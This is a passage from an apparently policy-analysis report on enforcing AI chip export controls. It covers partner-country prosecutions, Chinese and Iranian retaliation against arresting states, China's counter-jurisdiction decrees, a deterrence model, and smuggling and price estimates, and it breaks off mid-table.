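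Sceptics reply that partner governments bring light charges, or act only when Washington presses them. The Keelung case supports the first complaint, and The Korea Times notes that Taiwanese lawmakers and experts want the law changed. Singapore's charges do not fit that complaint well, since they carry the same maximum penalty as the American ones, though nobody yet knows what penalties its judges will impose.

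The evidence on US pressure is mixed. In January 2025 American lawmakers named Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that failed to stop shipments to China, and the raids came weeks later. Malaysia introduced its permit days after the press reported that the US was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. Singapore insists its investigation began with an anonymous tip, not a request from any government. Pressure may have affected the timing, but it does not easily explain why Singapore was still charging new people in November 2026 while complaining publicly that the US would not help.

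Singapore faced a harder case with Alice Huang, then the head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. On the day BIS officials visited the company in June 2025, the police interviewed Huang, a Hong Kong resident, and took her passport, which they kept for eight months. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to charge her over the server declarations. They gave her a stern warning for understating her role to investigators, let her leave, and barred her from returning.

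Nine months later the press reported allegations that she was a Chinese spy, which Singapore says it never investigated. Singapore has an extradition treaty with the US and American officials knew where she was, but the ministry's account mentions no request to arrest her. Her release is therefore weaker evidence of leniency than it may look to an American critic. Six other people are still under investigation along with Megaspeed, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

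## What retaliation have these arrests and sanctions provoked?

Taiwan and Singapore have charged chip brokers in their own courts without any known reprisal from Beijing. But after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States, China detained two Canadians, sentenced a third to death and stopped buying much of Canada's canola, while it went on negotiating a trade deal with Washington. Iran used a similar method against Italy in 2024 and secured the release of an Iranian held there within four weeks. China has since passed laws to punish people who help enforce foreign rules.

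### Kovrig, Spavor and Schellenberg

On 8 December 2018, a week after Meng's arrest, a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned Canada's ambassador and warned of serious consequences if Canada did not free her. Two days later Chinese officers detained Michael Kovrig in Beijing and Michael Spavor in Dandong, on the North Korean border. Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, worked for the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts. Spavor ran a business that arranged sporting and cultural visits to North Korea.

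Interrogators questioned Kovrig and Spavor for up to eight hours a day and denied them lawyers, and guards reportedly left the lights on in their cells around the clock. Prosecutors charged both men with spying in June 2020. Courts tried them behind closed doors in March 2021, and Spavor's hearing lasted two hours. In August a court sentenced Spavor to 11 years, but no court announced a verdict on Kovrig. Both men flew home on 24 September 2021, the day Meng left Vancouver, after 1,019 days in detention.

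Western governments call this hostage diplomacy, the detention of foreign nationals to extract concessions from their government. China has always denied that the cases were connected. Its foreign ministry said that Kovrig and Spavor had applied for bail on medical grounds and that Meng's case was a separate matter. Spavor later accused Kovrig of secretly passing on to Canadian officials what Spavor had told him about North Korea, and in 2024 Spavor reached a settlement with the Canadian government, reportedly worth C$7 million. Canada denies that Kovrig was a spy.

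The link between Meng's arrest and China's detention of the two Canadians is about as well established as it could be without an admission. China detained both men on the same day, nine days after her arrest, and both left China on the day she left Canada. Even if Chinese investigators had some reason to suspect them, that would not explain the timing. Chinese officials also connected the cases. In January 2019 China's ambassador in Ottawa, Lu Shaye, answered Canadians who called the detentions a reprisal by describing them as "China's self-defence". In June 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman suggested that ending Meng's extradition case could help to resolve that of the two Canadians.

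The evidence that China retaliated against Robert Schellenberg is more mixed. Chinese police had arrested him in 2014 over a plan to smuggle 222 kilograms of methamphetamine to Australia, and in November 2018, before Meng's arrest, a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He appealed, and on 29 December an appeal court ordered a retrial. Sixteen days later, after a one-day hearing, the trial court sentenced him to death. China often imposes death sentences for much smaller amounts, so the original sentence was arguably the unusual one. But the first trial had taken more than two years to produce a sentence, and the speed of the retrial is difficult to explain without Meng's arrest.

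An appeal court upheld Schellenberg's death sentence in August 2021, a day before Spavor's verdict and during Meng's final hearings. Schellenberg was not released with the others. In February 2026, weeks after Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, visited Beijing to repair relations, China's top court overturned the death sentence and sent the case back to a lower court.

### Abedini and Sala

Italian police arrested Mohammad Abedini, an Iranian engineer, at Malpensa airport on 16 December 2024. American prosecutors alleged that his company in Tehran made the navigation system of a drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan that January, and that he used a Swiss front company to obtain American parts. On the same day, agents in Massachusetts arrested his alleged partner, who worked for an American chipmaker.

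Three days later Iranian officers detained Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist in Tehran on a valid press visa. They held her in solitary confinement in Evin prison and accused her only of breaking the laws of the Islamic Republic. Iran's government said that her detention was not a reprisal, but its embassy in Rome, in a single public statement, promised Sala good treatment and asked Italy to free Abedini.

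Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, flew to Florida on 4 January 2025 to see President-elect Donald Trump. Iran released Sala four days later. On 12 January the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, asked the Milan appeals court to release Abedini. Italian law obliges a court to free someone held for extradition if the minister requests it. Abedini was back in Iran that day, before the court had held a hearing on the American extradition request.

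Nordio's legal explanation was that violating IEEPA, the American sanctions statute, had no equivalent in Italian law, and that the US had produced no evidence for its other charges, which concerned support for a terrorist organisation. The first objection, double criminality, is common in export cases, but it was weaker than it sounded because the EU had banned the export of drone components to Iran in July 2023, and a judge might well have found the Italian penalties for breaking that ban close enough. Most observers concluded that the government had made an exchange and found a legal reason for it afterwards.

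Canada's government could also have ended its case early, because the justice minister had the power to withdraw an extradition at any time. In June 2020, 19 prominent Canadians, among them former ministers and a former Supreme Court judge, urged Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, to use that power and bring Kovrig and Spavor home. He refused, saying that giving in would put other Canadians at risk. Italy, faced with the same choice, got its citizen back in 20 days and released the suspect, while Canada waited almost three years. Kovrig and Spavor came home only after American prosecutors made a deal with Meng.

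### Canola, pork and the question of who pays

China also put pressure on Canadian trade. It had bought about C$2.7 billion of Canadian canola seed in 2018, some 40% of Canada's exports of the crop. In March 2019 Chinese customs revoked the import permits of Richardson and Viterra, two of Canada's largest grain companies, and said inspectors had found pests in their shipments. Other exporters could still sell, but at lower prices and in smaller amounts. Canada's canola industry estimated it had lost between C$1.54 billion and C$2.35 billion by August 2020. China restored the permits in May 2022, eight months after Meng's return.

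In June 2019 China stopped importing Canadian beef and pork as well, after finding forged health certificates. Canadian officials confirmed that some certificates were fake, so the ban had a genuine trigger, although halting all meat from the country was a severe response. China lifted the ban in November, when a pig disease had destroyed much of its own herd and it needed the pork. (The tariffs China put on Canadian canola in 2025 had a different cause, Canada's tariffs on Chinese electric cars.)

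The United States, which had asked for the arrest, suffered much less. On the evening Meng was arrested, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed over dinner in Buenos Aires to a truce in their trade war. In January 2020, with Meng on bail in Vancouver and Canadian canola still restricted, China signed an agreement to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, including farm produce. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, China responded by announcing its own "unreliable entity list", but it did not name any American company for years.

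A government in Beijing or Tehran has good reasons to punish the state that made the arrest rather than the US. That state holds the suspect and can release them, whereas the US can only withdraw its request. It is also usually smaller. China could do without Canadian canola, but a similar measure against the US would have invited tariffs that hurt China too. An ally that honours an extradition treaty therefore exposes itself to retaliation that the treaty does not address, and gets nothing from the prosecution. American prosecutors later used Meng's statement against Huawei in Brooklyn, but Canadian farmers did not benefit.

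Washington could share the burden of retaliation, for example by compensating exporters or by making the release of detained foreigners a condition of its own agreements with Beijing. It pressed for the release of Kovrig and Spavor, and the deal with Meng finally freed them. But it did not delay its trade agreement with Beijing to get them released, and Trump's offer to intervene for Meng suggested to Canadians that they were facing retaliation over someone the United States was using as a bargaining chip.

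### Decree No. 835

China can deny that detentions and customs bans are retaliation, but they look arbitrary and frighten foreign businesses. Since 2020 it has been building legal tools that it can use openly. Decree No. 835 of April 2026 gathers many of them into a single regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes this decree and a companion decree on supply chains as organising and selectively expanding existing tools rather than inventing new legal concepts.

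The State Council approved China's rules against improper extraterritorial jurisdiction on 27 March, Premier Li Qiang signed the decree on 7 April and the government released it on 13 April, according to the text and official commentary translated by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters on trade controls. Published accounts differ on the date of issue. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* uses the date of signature, and the law firm Reed Smith uses the date of release. Caixin Global's *China rolls out new rules to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) gives 13 April as the date Li signed, which does not match the decree. The rules apply from publication, and lawyers disagree over whether that means 7 or 13 April, but nobody is known to have been affected by the difference.

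China's Ministry of Justice, working with other departments, first decides whether a foreign measure is "improper". Under the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), as published by the state news agency Xinhua, officials consider whether the measure breaks international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with the foreign state, whether China or its citizens suffer harm, and any "other factors". Meng's lawyers made a similar argument about connection when they objected to an American prosecution over a conversation in Hong Kong. If the ministry announces its finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so, though Chinese citizens and companies can apply for an exemption.

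Officials can then act against people who comply with the foreign measure anyway. They may call these people in for an interview and tell them to stop. If that fails, the ministry can issue a prohibition order to a particular person or company. Anyone who disobeys risks fines, limits on trade and data transfers, and a ban on leaving China. China can also put foreigners who promote or take part in the measure on a "malicious entity list". It can refuse them visas, deport them, freeze their property in China, forbid Chinese people to deal with them, and extend these penalties to organisations they control. The government can also take countermeasures against the foreign state itself, in areas from trade to foreign aid.

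Suppose American officials ask the compliance manager of a server company in Shanghai for records of a suspicious sale. If the ministry had identified their inquiry as improper, the manager could not lawfully help without permission. A prohibition order might follow, and then a ban on going home. Even without an order, the Chinese customer could sue the manager or the company for its losses. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* warns that executives who approve ending a contract are exposed too, and that a foreign company with no operations in China could still be sued there. Separate Chinese laws on export controls and judicial assistance also apply. Since 2018, the judicial assistance law has forbidden people in China to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without approval.

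The malicious entity list could, on its face, include a foreign prosecutor, a police officer who makes an arrest or a bank employee who testifies. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (CTILS, 2026), written by Chinese lawyers, expects the list to be used mainly against politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers rather than businesses. It also stresses that a company faces administrative penalties only after it defies a prohibition order. A manager with a flat and a job in Shanghai would lose far more from a listing than a constable in Vancouver with no plans to visit China.

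China has used the decree cautiously. *State Council Decree 835*, by the European law firm CMS, counts two identifications by late August 2026. Both targeted requests for information held in China, made in EU foreign-subsidy investigations of the security-scanner maker Nuctech in May and the online retailer JD.com in August. CMS found no prohibition orders and no names on the malicious entity list. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026), which relays the justice ministry's account, mentions the same two cases and none involving the US. Squire Patton Boggs attributes such restraint to the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and sees the decree as a tool that Beijing built during the truce and can hold in reserve.

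China issued its first blocking order under its 2021 blocking rules, not under the newer Decree No. 835, with which people often associate it. On 2 May 2026 the Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese citizens and companies to recognise or obey American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners that had allegedly bought Iranian oil. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) explains that the ministry used the 2021 rules because the decree leaves disputes over China's trade with third countries to them. An order against American limits on chip sales from Malaysia to China would probably also use those rules, while the arrest of a Chinese executive would fit the decree better.

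Chinese courts are enforcing related laws as well. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* describes a ruling that China's top court published in June 2026. A Singaporean shipping company had refused to deliver goods worth almost 5 million yuan because of foreign sanctions on the sender. A Shanghai court ordered it to compensate the Hong Kong company that had lost the goods, although Singaporean law governed the contract. A shipping company that complies with US sanctions may now have to pay compensation in China, even when no one has been arrested.

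### Borrowed tools

Many of China's recent measures resemble American ones, most closely in export rules. In October 2025 China required licences for some foreign-made goods that contained controlled Chinese rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, or that were made with controlled Chinese technology. The requirement works like the American foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq, it was the first time China's commerce ministry had tried to apply its export controls outside the country. It came days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms, and both governments suspended their rules after the Busan meeting.

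China continued to apply export controls outside its borders after the truce. In June 2026 it put ten American companies on its export control list, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials and the drone maker Teal Drones. Tao and Qi (2026) report in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* that people in any country may no longer pass Chinese-made dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to those companies. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who resells a dual-use Chinese motor to Teal Drones now breaks Chinese law, much as one who resells an Nvidia server to Shenzhen breaks American law.

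China also sanctions executives by name. Its December 2025 sanctions covered ten individuals as well as 20 U.S. defense companies (Hamamoto, *China Lists 20 U.S. Defense Companies Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*). Senior managers of companies on the unreliable entity list cannot enter or work in China (Dechert, *2026 FDI and National Security Review*). Since September 2026, foreigners on Chinese sanctions lists have also faced entry bans of one to five years (Zhou 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). These penalties are lighter than an American asset freeze, since few foreign executives keep much money in China and foreign banks need access to dollars more than to yuan.

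Beijing has more power over its own citizens. Decree No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, lets officials impose an exit ban on a Chinese citizen who breaks export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can also be kept in China for six months to three years after returning, according to Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026). The lawyers Song and Guan note that officials must normally give written reasons and may not impose a ban solely because of a person's job or employer. By 6 November the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the ban against people who broke technology rules.

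*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that officials had already informally stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, apparently for fear that Western companies would poach them. These restrictions were not retaliation for an arrest, but they also keep possible defendants out of American prosecutors' reach, since an engineer who never leaves China cannot be detained at an airport in Milan.

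Foreign staff in China also face exit bans. The Jerusalem Post reports that the April decrees allow Beijing to impose them on employees of foreign companies that help enforce sanctions against China. People under an exit ban can usually live at home and go to work, so the measure is easier to defend than imprisonment, but it may give a government nearly as much leverage over their employer or country.

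### The 2021 declaration

In February 2021, with Kovrig and Spavor still in prison, Canada launched the Declaration Against Arbitrary Detention in State-to-State Relations. Nearly 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed it at the start, and more have joined since. They condemned the practice of arresting foreigners to gain leverage over another government, called for the release of people held this way and promised to work together.

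The declaration is not a treaty, and its supporters are not obliged to impose sanctions, accept lost trade or do anything else when a state seizes another country's citizen. It does not name any offender, though everyone understood that Canada had China in mind. An agreement to buy the canola that China refused would have helped Canada much more, but it would also have been much harder to negotiate because farmers in other countries gained from China's refusal.

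The text also doesn't explain how to tell an arbitrary arrest from a lawful one that happens to be convenient, which is the hardest question. China insisted that it had detained two spies under its own law and that Canada had seized an innocent executive for political reasons. Meng, however, had lawyers, bail and years of open hearings, while Kovrig and Spavor did not. That is a good distinction, but it is less convincing when an American president offers to trade the suspect. Governments that might want to exchange prisoners again also have reason to keep the commitment loose. When Iran seized Sala, Italy negotiated for her release on its own.

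### What predicts a reprisal?

Most arrests made at the request of the United States have drawn only protests. The cases below all concern technology or hacking, and each suspect was a citizen of a state on poor terms with Washington.

| Suspect | Arrest | Suspect's position | Known response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su Bin, Chinese | Canada, 2014 | Aviation businessman working with hackers | China detained a Canadian couple | Su agreed to go to the US |
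| Xu Yanjun, Chinese | Belgium, 2018 | Intelligence officer | Protests | Extradited after six months |
| Meng Wanzhou, Chinese | Canada, 2018 | Huawei's finance chief and its founder's daughter | Detentions, a death sentence, trade measures | Went home after a deal |
| Mohammad Abedini, Iranian | Italy, 2024 | Engineer accused of supplying the military | Iran detained Sala | Released by Italy |
| Xu Zewei, Chinese | Italy, 2025 | Alleged contract hacker | Protests | Extradited |
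| Alexander Suvorov, Russian | Sweden, 2025 | Alleged parts broker | Protests | Extradited |

Rank alone does not explain the pattern of retaliation. China did more for Meng than for anyone else, but it took no known action against Belgium over Xu Yanjun, an officer of its own Ministry of State Security. Su Bin, who had helped Chinese hackers steal plans of American military aircraft, was far less prominent than Meng, yet weeks after his arrest Chinese officers detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, who ran a coffee shop in Dandong. Su still consented to extradition in 2016 and pleaded guilty. China deported Kevin Garratt that September.

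Secrecy may have helped Belgium avoid retaliation. It held Xu Yanjun from April to October 2018, and the public learned of the case only once he was in Ohio, when China could no longer bargain with Belgium over him. Meng's arrest became news within days, at the start of a process expected to take years. But Italy held Xu Zewei for almost ten months in a public case and China only complained, so a long, visible case does not always lead to retaliation.

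Retaliation probably depends on the arresting state's relations with the suspect's government. China has twice detained Canadians after an arrest in Canada, but it is not known to have detained Europeans in response to an arrest in Europe. It may have judged Canada an easier target because Canada has a large trade in farm goods and no bloc to defend it. An EU member can ask 26 others for support, and China wants European markets to stay open as its access to the American market shrinks. Iran had less trade with Italy to lose, and an Italian journalist was in the country for it to detain.

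Diplomatic timing also seems to matter. In December 2018, Beijing did not want to wreck its truce with Trump, which gave it another reason to retaliate against Canada instead of the United States. Xu Zewei's extradition in April 2026 came during another truce, when any reprisal risked upsetting Washington as well as Rome. These cases are too few to establish a rule, and some reprisals may never become public, such as a contract that goes elsewhere or an exit ban that a family keeps quiet in the hope of resolving it.

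China's foreign ministry responded to the Huawei verdict of 24 November 2026, a conviction without an arrest, with a statement of support for Chinese companies. By early December there was no public sign that the verdict had disrupted talks with Washington. Yet it came within days of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, at what an AFP report in The New Indian Express called a politically sensitive time. A week before the verdict, China had condemned the new American chip rule and promised "necessary measures" in reply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

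One likely reason is that the case had no human defendants (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Beijing therefore had no citizen to bring home and no third country to pressure. The court has also not sentenced Huawei yet. If the penalty runs to billions of dollars, China will have a reason to raise it with the White House, as it did with the ban on ZTE in 2018.

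## Do arrests and personal sanctions reduce smuggling?

China's reprisals for Meng Wanzhou's arrest fell mostly on Canada. Whether arrests are worth such reprisals depends on how much smuggling they prevent, and the evidence on this is thin. AI chips became scarcer and much more expensive in China after the American arrests of March 2026. But suppliers and regulators were also cutting off other routes that year, and buyers in China still face little risk from American prosecutors.

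### A simple model of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the expected gain from a crime against its expected cost. For a smuggler, a simple version of the cost is:

expected cost = q × [r × c × L + (1 − r) × T]

Here q is the chance that prosecutors charge the smuggler, r the chance that police can then make an arrest, and c the chance that a court convicts. L is the loss from prison and forfeiture. T is the loss from sanctions and having to avoid foreign travel for someone who is charged but never caught. The formula leaves out legal fees and time in custody before an acquittal.

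Court papers seldom give a smuggler's profit. The Florida group allegedly received $3.89 million from China, but part of that presumably paid for the chips. This example assumes that a broker in California and a buyer in Shenzhen each stand to gain $2 million. The other numbers below are also illustrative. The value of q is based on the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling that assumes about a quarter of diverted computing power has been discovered.

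| | Broker in California | Buyer in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $2 million | $2 million |
| q, chance of a charge | 25% | 25% |
| r, chance of arrest | 95% | 2% |
| c, chance of conviction | 90% | 90% |
| L, prison and forfeiture | $10 million | $10 million |
| T, sanctions and no travel | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected cost | about $2.2 million | about $0.2 million |

On these numbers, the broker is only slightly better off staying out of the trade. If q falls to 10%, the expected cost drops to about $0.9 million and smuggling becomes profitable. A q that low is plausible because Epoch AI's figure counts chips that journalists traced as well as those in criminal cases, so the chance of a charge is probably below 25%.

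The buyer in Shenzhen would go ahead even if a charge were certain, because the expected cost would be only about $0.7 million. With q at 25%, sanctions would have to cost the buyer about $8 million to outweigh the gain. They could conceivably cost that much for an executive with houses and savings abroad, but not for most buyers. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the buyer doesn't risk arrest at home either.

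Large profits weaken the threat of prosecution even in California. The head of the Taiwanese dealer Flying Tiger allegedly received more than $21.2 million. If a Californian broker made that much in profit, and a court would confiscate all of it on conviction, the chance of being charged would have to be about 85% to make the scheme not worth the risk. Confiscation grows with the profit, but the prison term grows much more slowly.

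The risk of being charged accumulates over repeated deals, so a broker with a 5% risk on each deal has about a 40% chance of being charged after ten. The true figure may be higher, because a seized phone or set of accounts can reveal all the earlier deals. However, many brokers probably do not reason this way, and how far they are deterred depends on their own guess about the risk, whether or not it is accurate.

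### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the period to the end of 2025 was smuggled computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

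Epoch AI reached that figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted this sum for claims that might be false or overstated and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of chip dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

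The two methods broadly agree, but both depend on guesses. The assumed detection rate ranges from 10% to 80%, and its central value comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, the Supermicro scheme and the Singapore company Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. Singapore police decided not to charge Megaspeed's former head over server declarations, and Epoch AI allows that none of the company's missing chips may have reached China.

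Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers moved to newer models. These figures provide little evidence about deterrence because they stop at the end of 2025, when prosecutors had announced only three of the six large chip cases. Part of the rise also came from the temporary American ban on the H20, which pushed buyers towards the black market.

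No comparable estimate for 2026 has become prominent. In December, senators pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang to say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls the answers "evasive and noncommittal".

### Prices since the arrests

In late 2025 a server with eight B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China. By April 2026 it cost 7 million yuan, or $1 million, nearly double the American list price of about $550,000 (The Next Web, 2026). Four industry sources told Reuters that prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply once the black market came under pressure (The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). The Supermicro arrests took place in March 2026.

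Buyers then turned to older equipment. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that by June, servers built on the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. B300 servers reached $2.8 million in early November and about $3 million by December. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) quotes Shenzhen dealers who had run out of B300 servers and were offering H200s, H100s or even A100s instead. This suggests that fewer of the best chips were getting in, and not only that demand rose.

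The cost of renting a B300 in the US fell by about 7% between October and late November, while in China it rose by almost 10% in the second half of November. Worldwide demand therefore cannot explain the Chinese shortage. Demand within China can explain some of it, and Reuters' sources named that demand as a cause alongside the crackdown.

The arrests in particular are much harder to credit. The steepest rise came between the summer and early November, when American prosecutors announced only one large new chip case. In that period Nvidia also began to limit how much computing power its partners abroad could rent to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The new American rule on remote access followed in mid-November, just as Nvidia stopped its licensed sales of H200s. The spring rise fits the arrests better, though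 it had begun before them.

Scarcity also raises the reward for the next smuggler. In late 2025 a B300 server sold in China for only about $40,000 more than its American list price. At a price of $3 million, the gap is about $2.45 million, which a single chain of brokers can share on each server. If the threat of prison is barely enough to deter a broker from a $2 million gain, the same broker may take the risk for $4 million. Successful enforcement therefore has to become more effective to keep deterring smugglers, unless buyers give up. Some may be doing so, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started to shift their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting that 方 cites.

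### Certainty, severity and the people who do the catching

In the formula, doubling q adds as much to the broker's expected cost as doubling the other losses, but real offenders do not seem to treat the two alike. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters more consistently than the severity of the sentence. People tend to discount a long sentence that may begin years from now, and few know the maximum. ECRA already allows 20 years, so raising the maximum would probably achieve little.

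Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and chip brokers may weigh risks more carefully than burglars do. But a 2016 review of corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues points in a similar direction. It found that legal penalties alone had little effect and that results were better where regulators combined several measures, including regular inspections.

How likely smugglers are to be caught depends largely on the number of investigators. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. BIS asked for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal year 2026, and Congress gave it $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The bureau's $450 million request for 2027 would fund 1,077 positions, including 290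 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible, since the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials alone was larger than the bureau's whole budget for the year. But an agency that justifies its agents by the fines they bring in has a reason to investigate rich manufacturers, even though most smugglers are small brokers whose companies have no assets to collect.

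Lost experience also takes time to replace, even with more money. Most of the bureau's senior leaders were forced to retire early in the first two months of Trump's second term, according to Export Compliance Daily reporting cited in Gibson Dunn's *Mixed messaging or mission pivot?* (2025).

### Naming without reaching

If the 2014 indictment is right, Li Fangwei, a metals trader from Dalian, kept trading despite being named and having his assets frozen for years. He faced almost no chance of arrest.

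The measures still cost him money. The government seized funds from his banking network equal to about four-fifths of the dollar business that prosecutors said they had found. Few criminal fines take so large a share of turnover, and this seizure needed no arrest. But a smuggler can avoid that risk by switching from dollars to yuan or cash, though he then loses suppliers who want dollars.

Li's case shows that sanctions can fail to stop a determined trader. It does not show whether they reduced the trade, because nobody knows how much Li would have sold if the US had left him alone, or how many other traders in Dalian chose another business after seeing what happened to him.

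### Other ways an arrest can work

An arrest can reduce smuggling by breaking up a network, even if it deters no one else. The Supermicro scheme accounts for about half of all the diverted computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so closing it must have mattered. But BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company at the centre of the scheme long before prosecutors announced the charges, so much of the disruption may have come from that administrative order. The arrests also removed two people who could have built another route.

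The disruption from arrests tends to fade as others replace the people arrested. High prices in late 2026 suggest that replacements had not restored the supply of B300s nine months after the Supermicro arrests, but later restrictions make it impossible to tell how much of the shortage the prosecutions caused.

Arrests also produce information. Alan Hsu agreed to cooperate, and Ting-Wei Sun may do so under his deal. Such witnesses can lead agents to suppliers, banks and warehouses they did not know about. The information often comes late. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), who propose tracking chips by radio in *5G CATS*, point out that investigators reconstructed recent diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later, when the chips were long gone.

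Arrests and sanctions may do more by making banks and companies cautious than by scaring individual smugglers. Many Chinese technology firms avoid owning restricted Nvidia servers themselves because they worry about American sanctions, Reuters' sources said. These firms have foreign customers, investors and bank accounts, so they have a lot to lose. They can still rent the chips from smaller firms with less to lose, but this raises their costs and moves the legal risk onto people who are harder to find.

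One supplier's caution does not always stop a buyer from getting chips, either. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, McGuire writes. One supplier may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US rules did not prevent sellers from supplying a Chinese-owned firm inside the US, so a less cautious manufacturer could replace a cautious one without anyone breaking the law at that step.

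### Do reversals in Washington weaken the threat?

Critics argue that smugglers have little reason to take American threats seriously. Trump lifted the ban on ZTE as part of trade talks and approved H200 sales to China on the day prosecutors announced a case involving H200s. He has also suggested that sales of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, could begin in two or three years. *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 AI chips, with Commerce's approval, to companies linked to China's military. That is more than the documented number of smuggled chips, although many of those sold may have been less powerful models.

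Defenders of the prosecutors reply that prosecutions continued after Trump's H200 decision. Three of the six large cases, including the largest, came after it, and Sun pleaded guilty ten months after it. No court is known to have dismissed a chip case because the policy had changed, so a broker in California would have been seriously mistaken to rely on the decision.

The reply is strong on conviction and sentencing but weaker on the chance of being charged. Former officials told CBS News that Lutnick and others had interfered with investigations into Nvidia exports. According to Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), which quotes the CBS report, dozens of these investigations almost stopped in 2025, and frustrated Commerce agents began taking cases to the FBI. One source said, "Cases died inside Commerce." The sources are anonymous, and Lutnick is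 due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress in July that the bureau was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*).

If the allegations are true, this did more damage than the H200 decision, because when agents stop investigating, q falls for every smuggler at once, and q is the number that matters most for people within reach of American police. The six cases cannot refute the allegations, because cases dropped inside Commerce would not have led to indictments.

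Looser rules may also have reduced smuggling by making it less profitable. According to Epoch AI, black-market demand seemed to fall when the US first lifted the H20 ban. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the H200 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. A buyer who can get a licensed H200 has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. Such a drop in smuggling would count as a success only if the aim were to prevent crime, since the chips would reach China anyway.

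Congress may make the policy harder to reverse. McGuire expects it to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026. The Act would write the restrictions on Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. A trial can take longer than that, so someone caught smuggling B300s today could face a jury after it has become legal to sell the chips to China.

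## Could arrests enforce future controls on computing power?

The six large American chip cases all concern sales, and ECRA already makes an unlicensed sale a crime. Governments could also control who rents computing power through the cloud, whether chips report their location, and how much computation a developer uses to train an AI model. Each control would have different offenders, and police could arrest some of them far more easily than others.

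| Control | Likely offender | Where that person is | Evidence | A crime in other states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Broker, reseller or manufacturer's employee | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | Orders, shipping papers, payments, messages | Sometimes, usually as fraud or forgery |
| Remote access | Data-centre operator, or a tenant that hides its owner | Operator in a transit country; tenant's managers often in China | Contracts, billing and ownership records | Rarely, unless the tenant lied |
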